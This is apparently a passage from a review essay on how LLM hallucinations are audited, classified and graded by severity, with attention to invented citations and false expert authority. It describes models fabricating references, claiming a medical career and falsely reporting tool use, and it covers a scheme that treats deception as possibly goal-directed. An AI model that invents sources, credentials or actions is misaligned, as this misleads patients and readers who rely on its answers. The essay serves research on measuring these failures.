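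| Result | 146,932 estimated for 2025 | 4,046 over the whole period |

Zhao and colleagues first searched for each title in two large databases. They used GPT-4o-mini to set aside references to non-academic sources, corrected badly extracted titles and searched again, then looked up the rest in Google Scholar. Some real references always remain untraceable because they contain formatting errors or cite obscure publications. The share of untraceable references was fairly stable until late 2022, so the researchers used it as a baseline and counted only the excess as hallucinated. By August 2025 the excess was between 0.21% and 0.39% of references in three of the collections and 1.91% in SSRN, which holds working papers in social science and law. Their data ended that month, so the total for 2025 assumes that the trend continued.

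The wider range of papers explains only part of the gap between the audits. Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 hallucinated references in PubMed Central alone for August 2025, about twice as many as Topaz and colleagues found in more than three years. That estimate is scaled up from a 10% sample, but the two audits cover roughly similar numbers of PubMed Central papers per month.

The requirement for a PubMed identifier probably explains much more. An invented paper has no identifier of its own, so Topaz and colleagues could catch it only if somebody had attached another paper's identifier. They excluded the 23% of references that had none, where one would expect to find most invented papers. They also filtered out doubtful cases to avoid false accusations, so their total is best read as a minimum. In a check of the system, 91% of the references it flagged as fabricated were, but according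 to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026), they did not estimate how many it missed.

The larger estimate could be too high, because anything else that made references harder to trace after 2022 would add to the excess. If such a change affected 0.1% of references in PubMed Central, it would account for about 3,000 of the 8,140. Still, the excess is larger in papers and fields that show more signs of AI-assisted writing, as one would expect if language models caused most of it.

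A smaller study with manual checks also supports the larger estimate. Bienz and colleagues examined four supercomputing conferences and found 38 untraceable references in 13 of the 353 papers from 2025, and none in the papers from 2021. Their count includes heavily reworded titles as well as wholly invented papers. If each paper has 30 to 100 references, the 38 make up 0.1% to 0.4% of all references in the 2025 papers. That is close to the rates Zhao and colleagues found outside SSRN and far above the 0.004% in the *Lancet* audit.

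Both large audits found that the problem is growing and is spread across many papers, usually with only a few fabricated references in each. Topaz and colleagues found at least one fabricated reference in one of every 2,828 papers from 2023, one in 458 from 2025, and one in 277 from the first seven weeks of 2026. About 91% of the affected papers had only one or two. In one paper on urinary surgery, however, 18 of the 30 references they checked were fabricated. Each fabricated reference fitted the paper's narrow topic and named real urologists. Neither audit can establish that a language model wrote a particular reference, and Topaz and colleagues also mention deliberate misconduct and paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts, as possible causes.

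### Who gets the credit

Some invented references name people who do not exist, but many credit real researchers. Zhao and colleagues matched the names in untraceable arXiv references to author profiles. The researchers credited with nonexistent papers had 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than those credited in real references from the same field and month, and were somewhat more likely to have male names.

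We would expect this if models generate references by prediction, because prominent names appear more often in the training text. The same bias affects real references. In Naser's audit, the typical paper that a model cited correctly had between 359 and 1,133 citations, depending on the model, compared with 50 to 100 for a typical paper in those fields. Zhao and colleagues found a similar bias towards prominent authors in the valid references of papers that also contained untraceable ones. A reference checker would accept all of these real references, so removing the invented ones would leave most of the bias in place.

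### How an invented reference acquires a record

Invented references usually stay in a paper once it is public. Zhao and colleagues checked the journal versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had untraceable references and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team had flagged had not been corrected.

Publication also makes an invented reference look more real. Google Scholar can list a work just because other papers cite it, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries that match no real publication. A careful author who looks up an invented title may therefore find it listed. The audit accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it, so it would have missed invented titles that had already been cited that often. Future models may also learn these references from the published papers,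 and a text-matching tool would then find a document for each of them.

Bienz and colleagues describe a case in which somebody supplied a paper to match a faulty citation. A conference paper cited a work that did not exist at the place given, but a manuscript with the same title was on ResearchGate, a site where anyone can post papers. The manuscript was unfinished, with bullet points for paragraphs and empty figures. It was uploaded on the day of the conference's submission deadline, and the same profile has since added 40 similar papers.

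## How evaluations sort hallucinations by type

An evaluation might record the made-up trial in the migraine answer as a false fact, a faulty citation or a conflict with the training data, depending on the categories its designers chose. The results can't show how common a problem is if it has no category of its own, because it is counted together with other errors.

Kim and colleagues asked 24 researchers who had first-authored hallucination papers which dimensions of hallucination mattered most, and they gave more weight to why a model hallucinates than to where. *HACK* (2025) sorts hallucinations by cause, based on what the model knows and how certain it is. But the cause is rarely visible in the answer, so most evaluations compare the output with the user's input, the training data or the facts.

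### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination

According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025), the term "hallucination" first appeared in work on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the original sentence. Researchers studying summaries then applied it to any passage that the source document did not support, even a true one. By 2023 they commonly distinguished intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which the source is not enough to verify.

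This division needs a source text, but a user who asks how to prevent migraine supplies only a question. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, therefore redefined both terms for language models and made the training data the standard for extrinsic hallucination. A later paper, *Unmasking Hallucinations* (2026), uses the same two words in roughly the opposite way:

| | Intrinsic | Extrinsic |
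|---|---|---|
| Research on summaries | Contradicts the source text | Cannot be verified from the source text |
| Bang and colleagues | Contradicts the input or lacks support in it | Is inconsistent with the training data |
| *Unmasking Hallucinations* | Comes from a mismatch between learned knowledge and the facts | Comes from a lack of external information |

A true but unsupported sentence in a summary is extrinsic under the older definition and intrinsic under Bang and colleagues'. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* uses a third definition, which treats the correct answer as the source. If a model names Charles Dickens as the author of *Pride and Prejudice*, the error is intrinsic under the survey's definition. It would be extrinsic under Bang and colleagues', because nothing in the question contradicts the answer but the training data surely identifies Jane Austen as the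 author. Two published rates of "intrinsic hallucination" may therefore measure different things.

Bang and colleagues also separate hallucination from factuality, which they define as correctness according to an outside authority. They do not count a false answer as a hallucination if it agrees with the training data. They therefore regard TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, as a test of factuality, because models learn many of those misconceptions from human writing. The distinction helps developers because teaching a model to refuse when it is uncertain reduces hallucination without adding knowledge.

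The distinction can have odd results for a reader. If the training data included a supplement seller's page saying that magnesium is safe with every other medicine, claim 5 of the migraine answer would agree with the training data and would not be a hallucination, although it could still harm somebody. Claim 1, "I have treated migraine for 20 years", is harder to classify because the training data probably contains many similar sentences, but none of them is about the model.

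Outsiders rarely have access to a model's training data, so Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a stand-in, assuming that most advanced models trained on it. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) describes this as a documented approximation, whereas the assumption is unstated in other tests. Two of the three new tests in HalluLens ask about the content of Wikipedia pages. The third asks about things that do not exist, such as an invented animal species, and counts an answer as a hallucination if it treats the invention as real. Among 13 models from 2024, the rate ranged from 7% for the largest Llama 3.1 model to 86% for a small Mistral model. A question about Dr Helena Marsh would fit this test well, but it would not show how often a model introduces such a person without being asked.

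### Factuality and faithfulness

In a 2023 survey, Lei Huang and colleagues proposed another division, which many later schemes adopted. Factuality hallucinations conflict with the real world or have no basis in it. Faithfulness hallucinations conflict with the user's instructions, the supplied text or another part of the same answer.

An answer can meet one of these standards and fail the other. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the prompt gives Google's founding year as 2001 and the model answers 1998, which is correct but unfaithful to the prompt. If the model had repeated 2001, its answer would have been faithful to the prompt but factually wrong.

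Factuality hallucinations divide further into contradictions, which known facts refute, and fabrications, which nobody can verify. *Large Language Models Hallucination* uses a model that gives the wrong capital of Saudi Arabia as an example of contradiction, and one that says a Sarah Collins travelled to Mars as an example of fabrication. The boundary is unstable, since the Mars claim also contradicts the known fact that nobody has been there.

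The migraine answer has claims on both sides of this boundary. Claim 3 is mainly unverifiable, because it would be hard to prove that no Dr Helena Marsh works on headaches anywhere. Claim 4 names a journal and a year, so a reader could refute it by checking the 2019 issues of *Cephalalgia*. Precise details make an invented source look more convincing but also make it easier to disprove.

### Three more detailed schemes

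Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *HAD*, divide hallucinations into 11 categories. Seven concern faithfulness:

- **Instructions:** the wrong type of task, or a missed requirement such as length or tone.
- **Supplied text:** a contradiction of it, an unsupported addition to it, or an omission from it.
- **The output itself:** an internal contradiction, or an incoherent structure.

The other four concern factuality:

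- **Factual recall error:** a single wrong fact, such as an outdated answer about which club Lionel Messi plays for.
- **Factual inference error:** several facts confused or incomplete, for example because the answer mixes up two periods or omits a key detail.
- **Fabricated entity:** an invented person, object or concept. In one example, a "Sapphire Lattice" of underwater crystals makes tropical seas turquoise.
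- **Fictional attribution:** an invented claim or quotation about something real, such as secret negotiations between Tsar Nicholas II and the British government.

The definition of fictional attribution requires information that reliable sources can neither confirm nor directly disprove, but the annotation criteria require an error that careful analysis can refute. The false quotations in Rosenbaum's book would fit the intent of the category, but Lisa Feldman Barrett could disprove the one attributed to her by checking her own book.

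To build a test set, Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o insert errors of a given type into correct answers. Two of the researchers then judged whether each error fitted its intended type. They agreed on 80.56% of the items, and 66.37% passed. If an item passed only when both accepted it, they accepted about 76% of the items on average, and would have agreed on about 64% by chance. They also knew which type to expect, which made the task easier than choosing among 11 categories. A detector the team trained on similar data often confused recall errors with inference errors, and contradictions of the input with contradictions inside the output.

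Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, use seven categories for medical answers:

1. False or outdated medical facts
2. Incorrect, misrepresented or fabricated citations
3. Faulty medical reasoning
4. Neglected, distorted or fabricated context
5. Harmful or unsafe recommendations
6. Failure to follow instructions
7. Other inaccuracies

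Because citations have their own category, Pan and colleagues could report that models with explicit reasoning made citation errors more often than other models, at 20% compared with 15.4%. But the category combines invented sources with real sources that the model misrepresents, as does the cluster for "fabricated sources or guidelines" in *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025). Neither scheme can therefore show whether a model is getting better at naming real papers while still misreporting what they found.

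Pan and colleagues used an automated detector to assign the categories. On 260 test cases, it agreed with the expert labels 81.9% of the time, for a Cohen's kappa of 0.638, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These figures measure only agreement on whether an answer contained a hallucination, not on its category, so the difference in citation errors is tentative.

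The third scheme covers all misleading output. In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this deception, which they define as output that systematically leads people to false beliefs, whether or not there is an intention to deceive. Their example is a model that tells a user, "This supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety." The model may lack accurate information, may have learned to agree with users, or may be pursuing a goal such as keeping the user engaged. Because the sentence is the same in all three cases, the scheme treats how goal-directed the behavior is as a separate dimension.

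The other two main dimensions can be applied to the text alone. One is what the output misrepresents:

- the world
- the model's own beliefs and uncertainty
- its reasoning
- its sources
- its capabilities

Two further categories, for promises and stated goals, apply only to goal-directed deception. The remaining dimension is how the output misleads, which can be through fabrication (producing false content), omission (leaving out relevant information) or pragmatic distortion (saying something technically true in a misleading way). Unlike the two medical schemes, this one separates an invented paper, which is a fabrication about sources, from a misgrounded citation, which is a pragmatic distortion about them.

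### Sorting the migraine answer

The table applies the definitions from these schemes to the five claims. Several placements are debatable.

| Claim | Xu and colleagues | Pan and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "I have treated migraine for 20 years" | No clear place; perhaps factual recall error | Other inaccuracies | Capabilities, fabrication |
| 2. Take 400 mg of magnesium a day | None, or factual inference error for the missing caution | Unsafe recommendation, if the missing caution is serious enough | World, omission |
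| 3. Dr Marsh is the authority | Fabricated entity | Citations, if a named expert counts as a reference | Sources, fabrication |
| 4. Her trial found 43% fewer attacks | Fabricated entity | Citations | Sources, fabrication |
| 5. Experts agree that it is safe with every other medicine | Factual recall error | False medical fact and unsafe recommendation | World, fabrication |

The schemes agree most closely on claim 4, because an invented trial is both a nonexistent entity and a false citation. But Xu and colleagues' category would group the trial with the Sapphire Lattice, so a reader could not tell from a high rate of fabricated entities whether a model was inventing experts or minerals.

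Claim 2 causes more disagreement because its main fault is that it omits the caution about dose and supervision. Xu and colleagues' "information omission" category covers only details missing from a supplied text, while Shi and colleagues' omission category has no such restriction.

None of the schemes records that claim 2 relies on claims 3 and 4 for its authority. They label each claim separately, and magnesium advice that is broadly right may get no label. Counting the labels in each category can therefore show that an answer contains an invented source, but not which advice the source was meant to support.

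### Claimed credentials and "experts agree"

Claim 1 fits best in Shi and colleagues' capabilities category, but not exactly, because the category covers statements about what a model can do, and twenty years of medical practice is a claim about the speaker's past. The category includes false reports of having used a tool, so Claude 3.5 Haiku's false claim to have used a calculator belongs there.

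In *HalluScore*, Alansari and Luqman (2026) suggest the term "anthropomorphism hallucination" for a model that invents human traits such as a gender, an age or beliefs. Their example is a model that answers "male" when asked its gender. The term comes close to naming hallucinated expert authority. A medical career would fit naturally among these traits, but Alansari and Luqman do not list professional qualifications, and they consider some invented human traits useful in conversation. An invented change of opinion may make a chat more engaging, but a model that invents a medical career gives a patient a false reason to follow its advice.

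The phrase "experts agree" in claim 5 is a separate problem from the false statement about safety. All three schemes in the table can record the false statement, but none has an obvious category for the unnamed experts. If the statement had been true, claim 5 would probably have gone unrecorded under the categories of Xu and colleagues or Pan and colleagues. Under Shi and colleagues' scheme, the phrase could count as a false source or a false claim of certainty.

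*Machine Bullshit* (2025) has a better match in its category of weasel words, which includes the phrase "many experts say". The paper describes such phrases as sounding authoritative while being impossible to verify. This category fits only half of claim 5, because weasel words avoid firm statements and "safe with every other medicine" is a firm statement. The paper's category for confident claims without evidence would cover the other half, but the paper classifies bullshit rather than hallucinations.

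The closest match for expert authority as a whole comes from research on manipulation. *But what is your honest answer?* (2025) includes a category called "False Credentials", in which a model is instructed to write misleading answers. The model should use specialist vocabulary, mention studies without proper citations and sound certain, for example when recommending supplements for insomnia. But it should also avoid directly claiming a professional qualification, so the category leaves out claim 1.

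None of the hallucination schemes examined here, including those above and two long lists, has a category for expert authority as such. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) has headings that range from fabricated entities to defamation and errors in computer code. *HalluPeer* (2026), a benchmark of errors in scientific peer reviews, has nine broad categories, including attribution failure and hyperbole, with subdivisions as fine as "Citation Year Substitution". A single search of arXiv for papers since January 2025 found no other candidate. The search did not cover PubMed or the wider web, so such a category may exist elsewhere.

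A category for hallucinated expert authority lets an evaluation measure how often an answer gives readers a false reason to trust it. Counting invented people, invented papers and false claims about the model separately is enough for a developer trying to fix each error, but it doesn't provide this measure because those errors are spread over several categories that also include many others.

### When doubt changes the label

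The schemes so far mostly classify what an answer asserts, but in HalluScore, a benchmark of 827 questions in Arabic, the label also depends on how the model presents its answer. Alansari and Luqman define a hallucination as an unsupported real-world fact, and call any other incorrect output an error. Annotators record a wrong answer as a hallucination if the model states it confidently, but as an error if the model expresses doubt.

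Another rule counts any answer containing a phrase such as "many people believe" as a factual hallucination. This makes some sense for questions about misconceptions, because a model can use such a phrase to pass on a false belief without openly endorsing it. "Experts agree" works similarly, but the unnamed people it refers to carry more authority. Read literally, however, the rule would also penalise an answer that says many people believe cracking their fingers causes arthritis and then correctly says that it does not.

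Including presentation in the definition, as Kim and colleagues' "confident incorrectness" also does, is useful because it singles out the errors that readers are least likely to check.

The disadvantage is that a model could lower its hallucination rate by adding doubt to everything, without becoming more accurate. "I'm not certain, but Dr Helena Marsh's trial found 43% fewer attacks" would probably escape the label, yet the reader would still think the doctor and the trial exist. Llama 4 Scout's invented surgical career would also be hard to judge, because it included modest remarks about rare conditions. Annotators would have to decide how much doubt is enough, and whether it applies to the false claim or to another part of the answer.

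HalluScore's labels can also miss hallucinated authority when an answer is partly correct. If the main answer is right but the model adds something false, the annotators label the answer "no hallucination" and mark the false passage separately. An annotator who accepted the magnesium advice could therefore label the migraine answer "no hallucination" and record Dr Marsh and her trial only as marked passages. Such passages were uncommon in the benchmark. Alansari and Luqman report rates of up to 0.04%, but these must be proportions (up to 4%), because one answer out of 827 is already 0.12%.

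The low rates may partly reflect the prompt, which told models to answer briefly and without details. Such answers leave little room to invent a trial or express doubt, so HalluScore is not a strong test of its own distinction between errors and hallucinations.

An evaluation can avoid much of this trade-off by recording correctness and expressed confidence separately. Researchers could then calculate the rate of confident errors and still count the tentative ones. The evaluation also needs a separate record of severity (the harm an error would cause if somebody acted on it), because a wrong dose stated tentatively may be more dangerous than a wrong date stated confidently.

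### What 50 benchmarks test

Shi and colleagues used their scheme to classify 50 existing benchmarks. They report that all 50 test fabrication and 18% test omission. Three touch on pragmatic distortion, but it is not the main subject of any. About 42% concern claims about the world.

The detailed tables do not fully match these totals. They list ten benchmarks (20%) as testing omission. One of these, AbstentionBench, is listed as testing only omission, so at least one benchmark does not test fabrication. These discrepancies are small and do not affect the general pattern.

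Evaluations probably test for fabrication most often because it is the easiest type to mark. A grader can compare a wrong date with the right one, but to mark an omission, somebody must first decide what the answer should have included. For the magnesium advice, that would include the upper limit and the need for supervision. AbstentionBench has a simpler task, which is to test whether models decline questions that have no good answer. It found that training models to reason made them 24% worse at declining, on average.

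Pragmatic distortion is harder still, because the grader has to judge what a reader would infer. For example, an assistant might support its magnesium advice by saying that an American guideline rated the treatment "probably effective". This would pass an ordinary fact-check because the 2012 guideline did give that rating, but a reader who didn't know the guideline had been retired would assume it was still in force.

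Only three of the 50 benchmarks concern sources. One checks medical citations, another tests whether models recognise references they have invented, and the third, CiteAudit, verifies scientific references. Shi and colleagues list all three under fabrication alone, which would leave no test for misgrounded citations. That classification may be slightly too narrow for CiteAudit, because its procedure includes matching a claim to a passage in the cited work.

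False credentials probably get even less attention. The benchmarks listed under capabilities mostly test whether models can predict their own performance or whether they hide their abilities. One covers a model's awareness of its own identity, which is more closely related, but none is described as testing whether a model claims to have a medical licence or a career.

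## How evaluations grade hallucinations by severity

Researchers use "severity" to mean at least three things: how far a claim is from the truth, what would happen if somebody acted on it, and how likely a reader is to believe it. The three can give very different ratings. An invented medieval poet is pure fiction but harms nobody, while a drug dose double the correct one is closer to the truth but could put a patient in hospital if the reader believes it.

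### What would happen if somebody acted on the answer

Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, graded errors by their consequences for patients. In May and June 2026 they asked five models 100 questions about orthodontics, the branch of dentistry that straightens teeth. The models had no web search. Of the 500 answers, 449 (89.8%) contained at least one hallucination, but only 65 (13.0%) contained one that could change a patient's treatment. These 65 make up the highest of three tiers:

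| Tier | Errors it covers | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical | An invented treatment protocol, an outdated clinical claim or a wrong number | 65 (13.0%) |
| Operational | An invented appliance, such as a bracket system that does not exist | 98 (19.6%) |
| Epistemic | A citation that the researchers could not confirm, or a finding credited to the wrong person or trial | 420 (84.0%) |

An answer with several kinds of error can count in more than one tier.

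The models differed much less in the clinical tier than in their overall rates. The share of answers with any hallucination ranged from 73% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 100% for Llama 3.3 70B, but the share in the clinical tier ranged only from 10% to 16%. Citations accounted for most of the gap in overall rates. Llama gave 10.8 citations per answer, nearly half of them untraceable, while Claude gave 3.0, about 16% of them untraceable. A hospital that chose a model by its overall hallucination rate would mostly be selecting for fewer untraceable citations. The study could have missed a real difference in clinical safety, because it had only a 56% chance of detecting a gap of six percentage points.

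The overall rate also includes 78 answers that counted only because a database request failed, which left their citations unverified. Excluding these answers lowers the rate to 74.2%.

### Why an untraceable citation is in the lowest tier

Allaf and Ozcan assigned each type of error to a severity tier by asking what a clinician who relied on it would do. Following an invented protocol changes how the clinician treats the patient, while failing to find a reference wastes time but leaves the recommended treatment the same.

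The objection is that readers need the reference to catch the other errors. If an answer attributes an invented protocol to a real paper, a clinician who opens the paper will see that the protocol isn't there. If the paper is invented too, the clinician cannot tell whether the protocol is wrong or only badly cited. Allaf and Ozcan accept this point and write that a fabricated citation "removes the reader's means of checking" a recommendation. They add that a clinician who kept making unsupported claims would lose credibility even if none of those claims changed a treatment.

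A low severity tier is reasonable for a hallucinated citation considered alone, but not for one that supports risky advice. A clinician who searches for the paper and cannot find it has a reason to distrust the rest of the answer, but this protects only people who check citations.

Lack of a source is a poor guide to whether a claim is wrong. In 53 answers, the models gave figures with little or no traceable support. Allaf and Ozcan judged that 9 of these answers contained a wrong figure and 36 had acceptable figures, and they could not decide on the other 8. Only the 9 answers with a wrong figure went into the clinical tier.

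### How firm the 13% figure is

Of the 100 questions, 20 asked directly about something that does not exist, and 25 mentioned an invented detail in an otherwise realistic question. The clinical tier included 26.7% of the answers to these 45 questions, compared with 1.8% of the answers to the other 55. The overall figure of 13.0% depends on this mix of questions, so it does not estimate how often an orthodontist would receive dangerous advice in ordinary use.

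The coding rules also created part of the contrast. They could identify an invented protocol only if the question already contained an invented element, so they would have missed a treatment that a model made up in reply to an ordinary question. The study therefore cannot measure unprompted inventions such as Dr Helena Marsh.

For questions with an invented element, the rules counted an answer as a hallucination if it was at least 500 characters long and contained no hedging phrase. They then assigned a tier based on what the question had invented. Answers about a made-up protocol went in the clinical tier, and answers about a made-up researcher or trial went in the lowest tier, whatever advice the model based on it. The rules could also have counted a long answer that said the protocol did not exist, unless the list of hedging phrases included denials.

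Allaf and Ozcan set the tiers themselves, after their main analysis, and no outside clinician rated the answers. To test how much their choice of tiers affected the results, they moved the boundary of the clinical tier. The tier included 11.4% of answers under the narrowest definition and 43.6% under the widest. Even the widest figure is less than half the overall hallucination rate, so clinically consequential hallucinations were less common than hallucinations overall under either definition, but how much less common depended on the boundary.

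### Omissions and risky language

Cao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-linguistic differences in responses to patient queries on osteonecrosis*, graded safety and hallucination separately. Their safety scale has four levels. Level 0 means no concern, and Level 1 is a minor omission that is unlikely to delay care or encourage unsafe behaviour. Only Levels 2 and 3, which are increasingly serious, count as unsafe. An answer with no false statements can still be unsafe because it leaves out a warning.

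Orthopaedic specialists graded 432 answers from six flagship models of 2026, including Claude Fable 5 and ChatGPT-5.6 Sol. The models answered questions, in English and Chinese, that patients might ask about osteonecrosis of the femoral head, a disease in which part of the hip bone dies. Eight answers (1.9%) contained a hallucination and 24 (5.6%) had a minor omission. None reached Level 2 or 3, though a sample of this size could easily miss a serious error that occurs in one answer out of 200.

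Several differences could explain why this hallucination rate is so far below 89.8%. Cao and colleagues used newer models with web access and asked ordinary questions without traps. They also judged factual claims against clinical guidelines and similar sources, whereas Allaf and Ozcan counted every citation they could not confirm. The two studies differ in too many ways to show which of these mattered most.

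*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) proposes scoring medical answers for language that could cause harm if a patient acted on it, without assessing whether the answer is true. Such language includes treatment instructions, warnings about when not to use a drug, and statements about urgency. Experts don't have to decide what is correct, but the score can't distinguish a right dose from a wrong one, because "take 400 mg of magnesium a day" is a treatment instruction either way.

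*Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) compared a score of this kind with a standard measure of factual hallucination. Across 300 answers from six models to 50 medical questions, the correlation was −0.065, statistically indistinguishable from zero. A low hallucination rate therefore doesn't indicate that a model avoids risky language. However, a weak correlation might be expected because the score ignores correctness, and the result does not mean that false medical statements are as safe as true ones.

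### How far the answer is from the truth

Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, graded the errors of 21 open-weight models on general knowledge. The benchmark has 10,000 questions in eight fields, including law, biology and finance. Judge models score each answer from 0 to 4 in steps of half a point:

| Score | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Correct | |
| 1 | A wrong detail in an essentially correct answer | A wrong middle name |
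| 2 | A wrong claim that a typical reader would rely on | The wrong year for a major event |
| 3 | A wrong central claim | The wrong law in answer to a legal question |
| 3.5 | A confident invention in one part of the answer | |
| 4 | A large part of the answer invented, with no sign of doubt | A court case that never happened |

Besides distance from the truth, the scale's middle scores depend on what a reader would conclude, and its top two require confidence. The scale also ranks invention above any other error, so a nonexistent book on gardening would score higher than the wrong law in answer to a legal question. Wang found that 39% of the errors scored between 2 and 4 were fabrications, compared with none of those scored 0.5 or 1, partly because the top of the scale is reserved for fabrications.

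Wang summarises each model's errors with a formula that seismologists use for earthquakes, which are also mostly small:

log₁₀ N(m) = a − b × m

N(m) is the number of errors with a severity of at least m. The constant a reflects the total number of errors, and the slope b describes how quickly errors become rarer as severity rises. If b is 1, N(m) falls to a tenth of its value with each additional point on the scale. If b is smaller, a larger share of the errors are serious.

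Two models can have similar error rates and different slopes. Of the 210 possible pairs among the 21 models, Wang reports 85 with error rates within five percentage points of each other and slopes whose 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. This count uses human scoring, and it falls to 31 with scores from judge models. The smaller count is easier to assess because the human study that Wang describes in most detail covers only 519 answers, about 35 for each of 15 models.

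Wang's main example compares DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B, which both answered 58.6% of the questions incorrectly. DeepSeek's slope was 0.655 and Ministral's was 1.122. At these slopes, the number of errors falls with each additional point of severity by a factor of about 4.5 for DeepSeek and 13 for Ministral.

### Problems with the slope

The full results do not support this example. Wang's method sets a cut-off for each model and fits the slope only to the errors at or above it. DeepSeek's cut-off is 0.5, which includes all of its errors, while Ministral's is 2.5, which includes only the most serious 4%. Wang also converts the scores into expected errors per million questions, and these are almost the same for the two models at a severity of 3 or more: 4,261 for DeepSeek and 4,260 for Ministral. At 2.5 or more, DeepSeek has fewer (11,028 compared with 18,291), although it is supposed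 to have the heavier tail.

Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-Next-80B have error rates of 60.7% and 59.2%, but Llama makes about three times as many errors with a severity of 3 or more. When Wang compared counts of these serious errors directly, 58 pairs of models with similar error rates differed significantly. An error rate can therefore miss real differences in severity, and counting serious errors finds them more reliably than comparing slopes.

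The cut-off also determines whether larger models seem better or worse. Among 14 models, Wang found a correlation of −0.56 between size and slope, which suggests that larger models have heavier tails. With a cut-off of 1.5 for every model, the correlation is +0.84. Wang interprets this to mean that larger models make fewer small errors, but that a larger share of their remaining errors are fabrications.

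The choice of cut-offs may be a simpler explanation. Six of the 21 models have a cut-off of 3, and five of these have fewer than 10 billion parameters. All six have slopes above 1, perhaps because the scale ends at 4 and leaves little room for a long tail. The negative correlation does not mean that larger models make more serious errors. Gemma 3 4B made about 63,000 errors of severity 3 or more per million questions, compared with about 3,000 for the much larger Llama 4 Maverick. Those figures are rough, because the second judge often failed to return a score for the small models.

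The scores are not very reliable. Wang measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when graders agree perfectly. It was 0.37 for a single judge model and 0.55 for the average of two, compared with 0.66 for a single human rater and 0.85 for the average of three. A manual check of 340 answers that the judges had scored 2 found that a third should have scored 0 or 0.5. Some of these were correct answers with many qualifications, which the judges had mistaken for uncertainty. The error rates near 60% may therefore be too high, and the judges penalised careful wording much as the reward models penalised hedging.

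The judge models' ranking of 15 models by slope closely matched the human ranking, with a correlation of 0.89, which supports using models as judges. But the ranking depends on very fine distinctions. When Wang reduced the scale from nine levels to five, the new ranking correlated at only 0.16 with the original. In a pilot study, human raters could reliably distinguish only six of the nine levels.

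Judge models may also rank the severity of errors differently from people. In *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked 25 students and several models to rate picture descriptions that each contained one mistake. The students gave the lowest ratings to descriptions with the wrong gender, followed by those with the wrong clothing colour. Most of the models also gave low ratings for gender mistakes, but they rated colour mistakes about as leniently as age mistakes. The students' ranking differed from that of people in a similar experiment in 2020, so there is no single human standard for a judge model to match. These mistakes are very different from medical errors, but the same problem could arise wherever a judge model has to rank errors by severity.

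### How likely a reader is to believe it

Metzger and colleagues reported at the 2024 CHI conference that people trusted a mock-up chatbot more when it wrote in an authoritative style. Warning them beforehand that it might be wrong made no difference. Later experiments have focused on citations.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, showed people a commercial chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random and unrelated to the answer. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less. But checking was optional, so they may have checked because they already had doubts.

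Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger experiment with 4,927 participants, chosen to represent the adult population of the United States. Participants read answers from Google's AI search to nine questions on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. They rated each answer for accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness, and said whether they would share it with a friend. The researchers randomly varied what accompanied the text:

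- **Reference links** increased trust and willingness to share. The increase was the same whether the links were valid or were broken or hallucinated.
- **Highlighting of uncertain passages** reduced both. The reduction was smaller when the highlighting also marked passages in which the AI was confident.
- **An explanation of how AI search works** made no difference on average, although it told readers that high-quality web results reduce hallucination.

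The links were clickable, so participants could have discovered that some were false. Participants who saw links clicked more and spent more time on the results, but false links still raised trust as much as valid ones. Across all the AI versions, participants who trusted the answers more spent less time on them.

The result has two limits as evidence about medical advice. First, the references were false but the answers were Google's own, so Li and Aral did not test whether an invented source makes people accept a false claim. Second, links significantly increased trust in answers about inflation, police oversight and jobs replaced by AI, but not about health care or vaccines. People may be more careful about health, or the effect may have been too small to detect on a single question.

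Sources can also make people more sceptical. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites a user study in which explanations made people rely more on an AI's answers, right or wrong, while sources and visible inconsistencies made them rely less on the wrong ones. This does not necessarily contradict the other experiments. A reader who opens a real source may find that the answer is wrong, but an invented source can't be opened and read. Trust ratings also differ from reliance, since a source can make an answer look more credible in general and still expose a particular error.

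### The System Hallucination Scale

Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026), in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, offer a questionnaire that measures how reliable a chatbot seems to its users. First published in March 2026, it has ten statements, one positive and one negative for each of five aspects:

- factual accuracy
- sources
- logic
- deceptive presentation
- response to correction

For sources, the positive statement says that it was easy to find and verify them, and the negative one that the model often omitted or invented them. Users rate each statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The score for one aspect is

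s = (p − n) / 4

where p is the rating of the positive statement and n that of the negative one. The overall score is the average of the five, from −1 for a chatbot that seems completely unreliable to +1 for one that seems completely reliable.

In a validation study in late 2025, 193 people each tested two of five popular chatbots, producing 386 evaluations. They asked questions whose answers they knew or could check, and trick questions about people and events that do not exist. The average scores were 0.34 for accuracy, 0.31 for logic and 0.29 for response to correction, but only 0.18 for sources and 0.09 for presentation. Users agreed in 43.8% of the evaluations that the chatbot had presented false information in a confident and misleading way, but in only 22.8% that it had frequently produced false information.

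Users therefore saw the main weaknesses in the two aspects closest to hallucinated authority. The scores do not represent everyday use, because the trick questions were designed to provoke hallucinations. Müller and colleagues did not check the answers themselves and have not yet compared the scale with any objective measure of hallucination.

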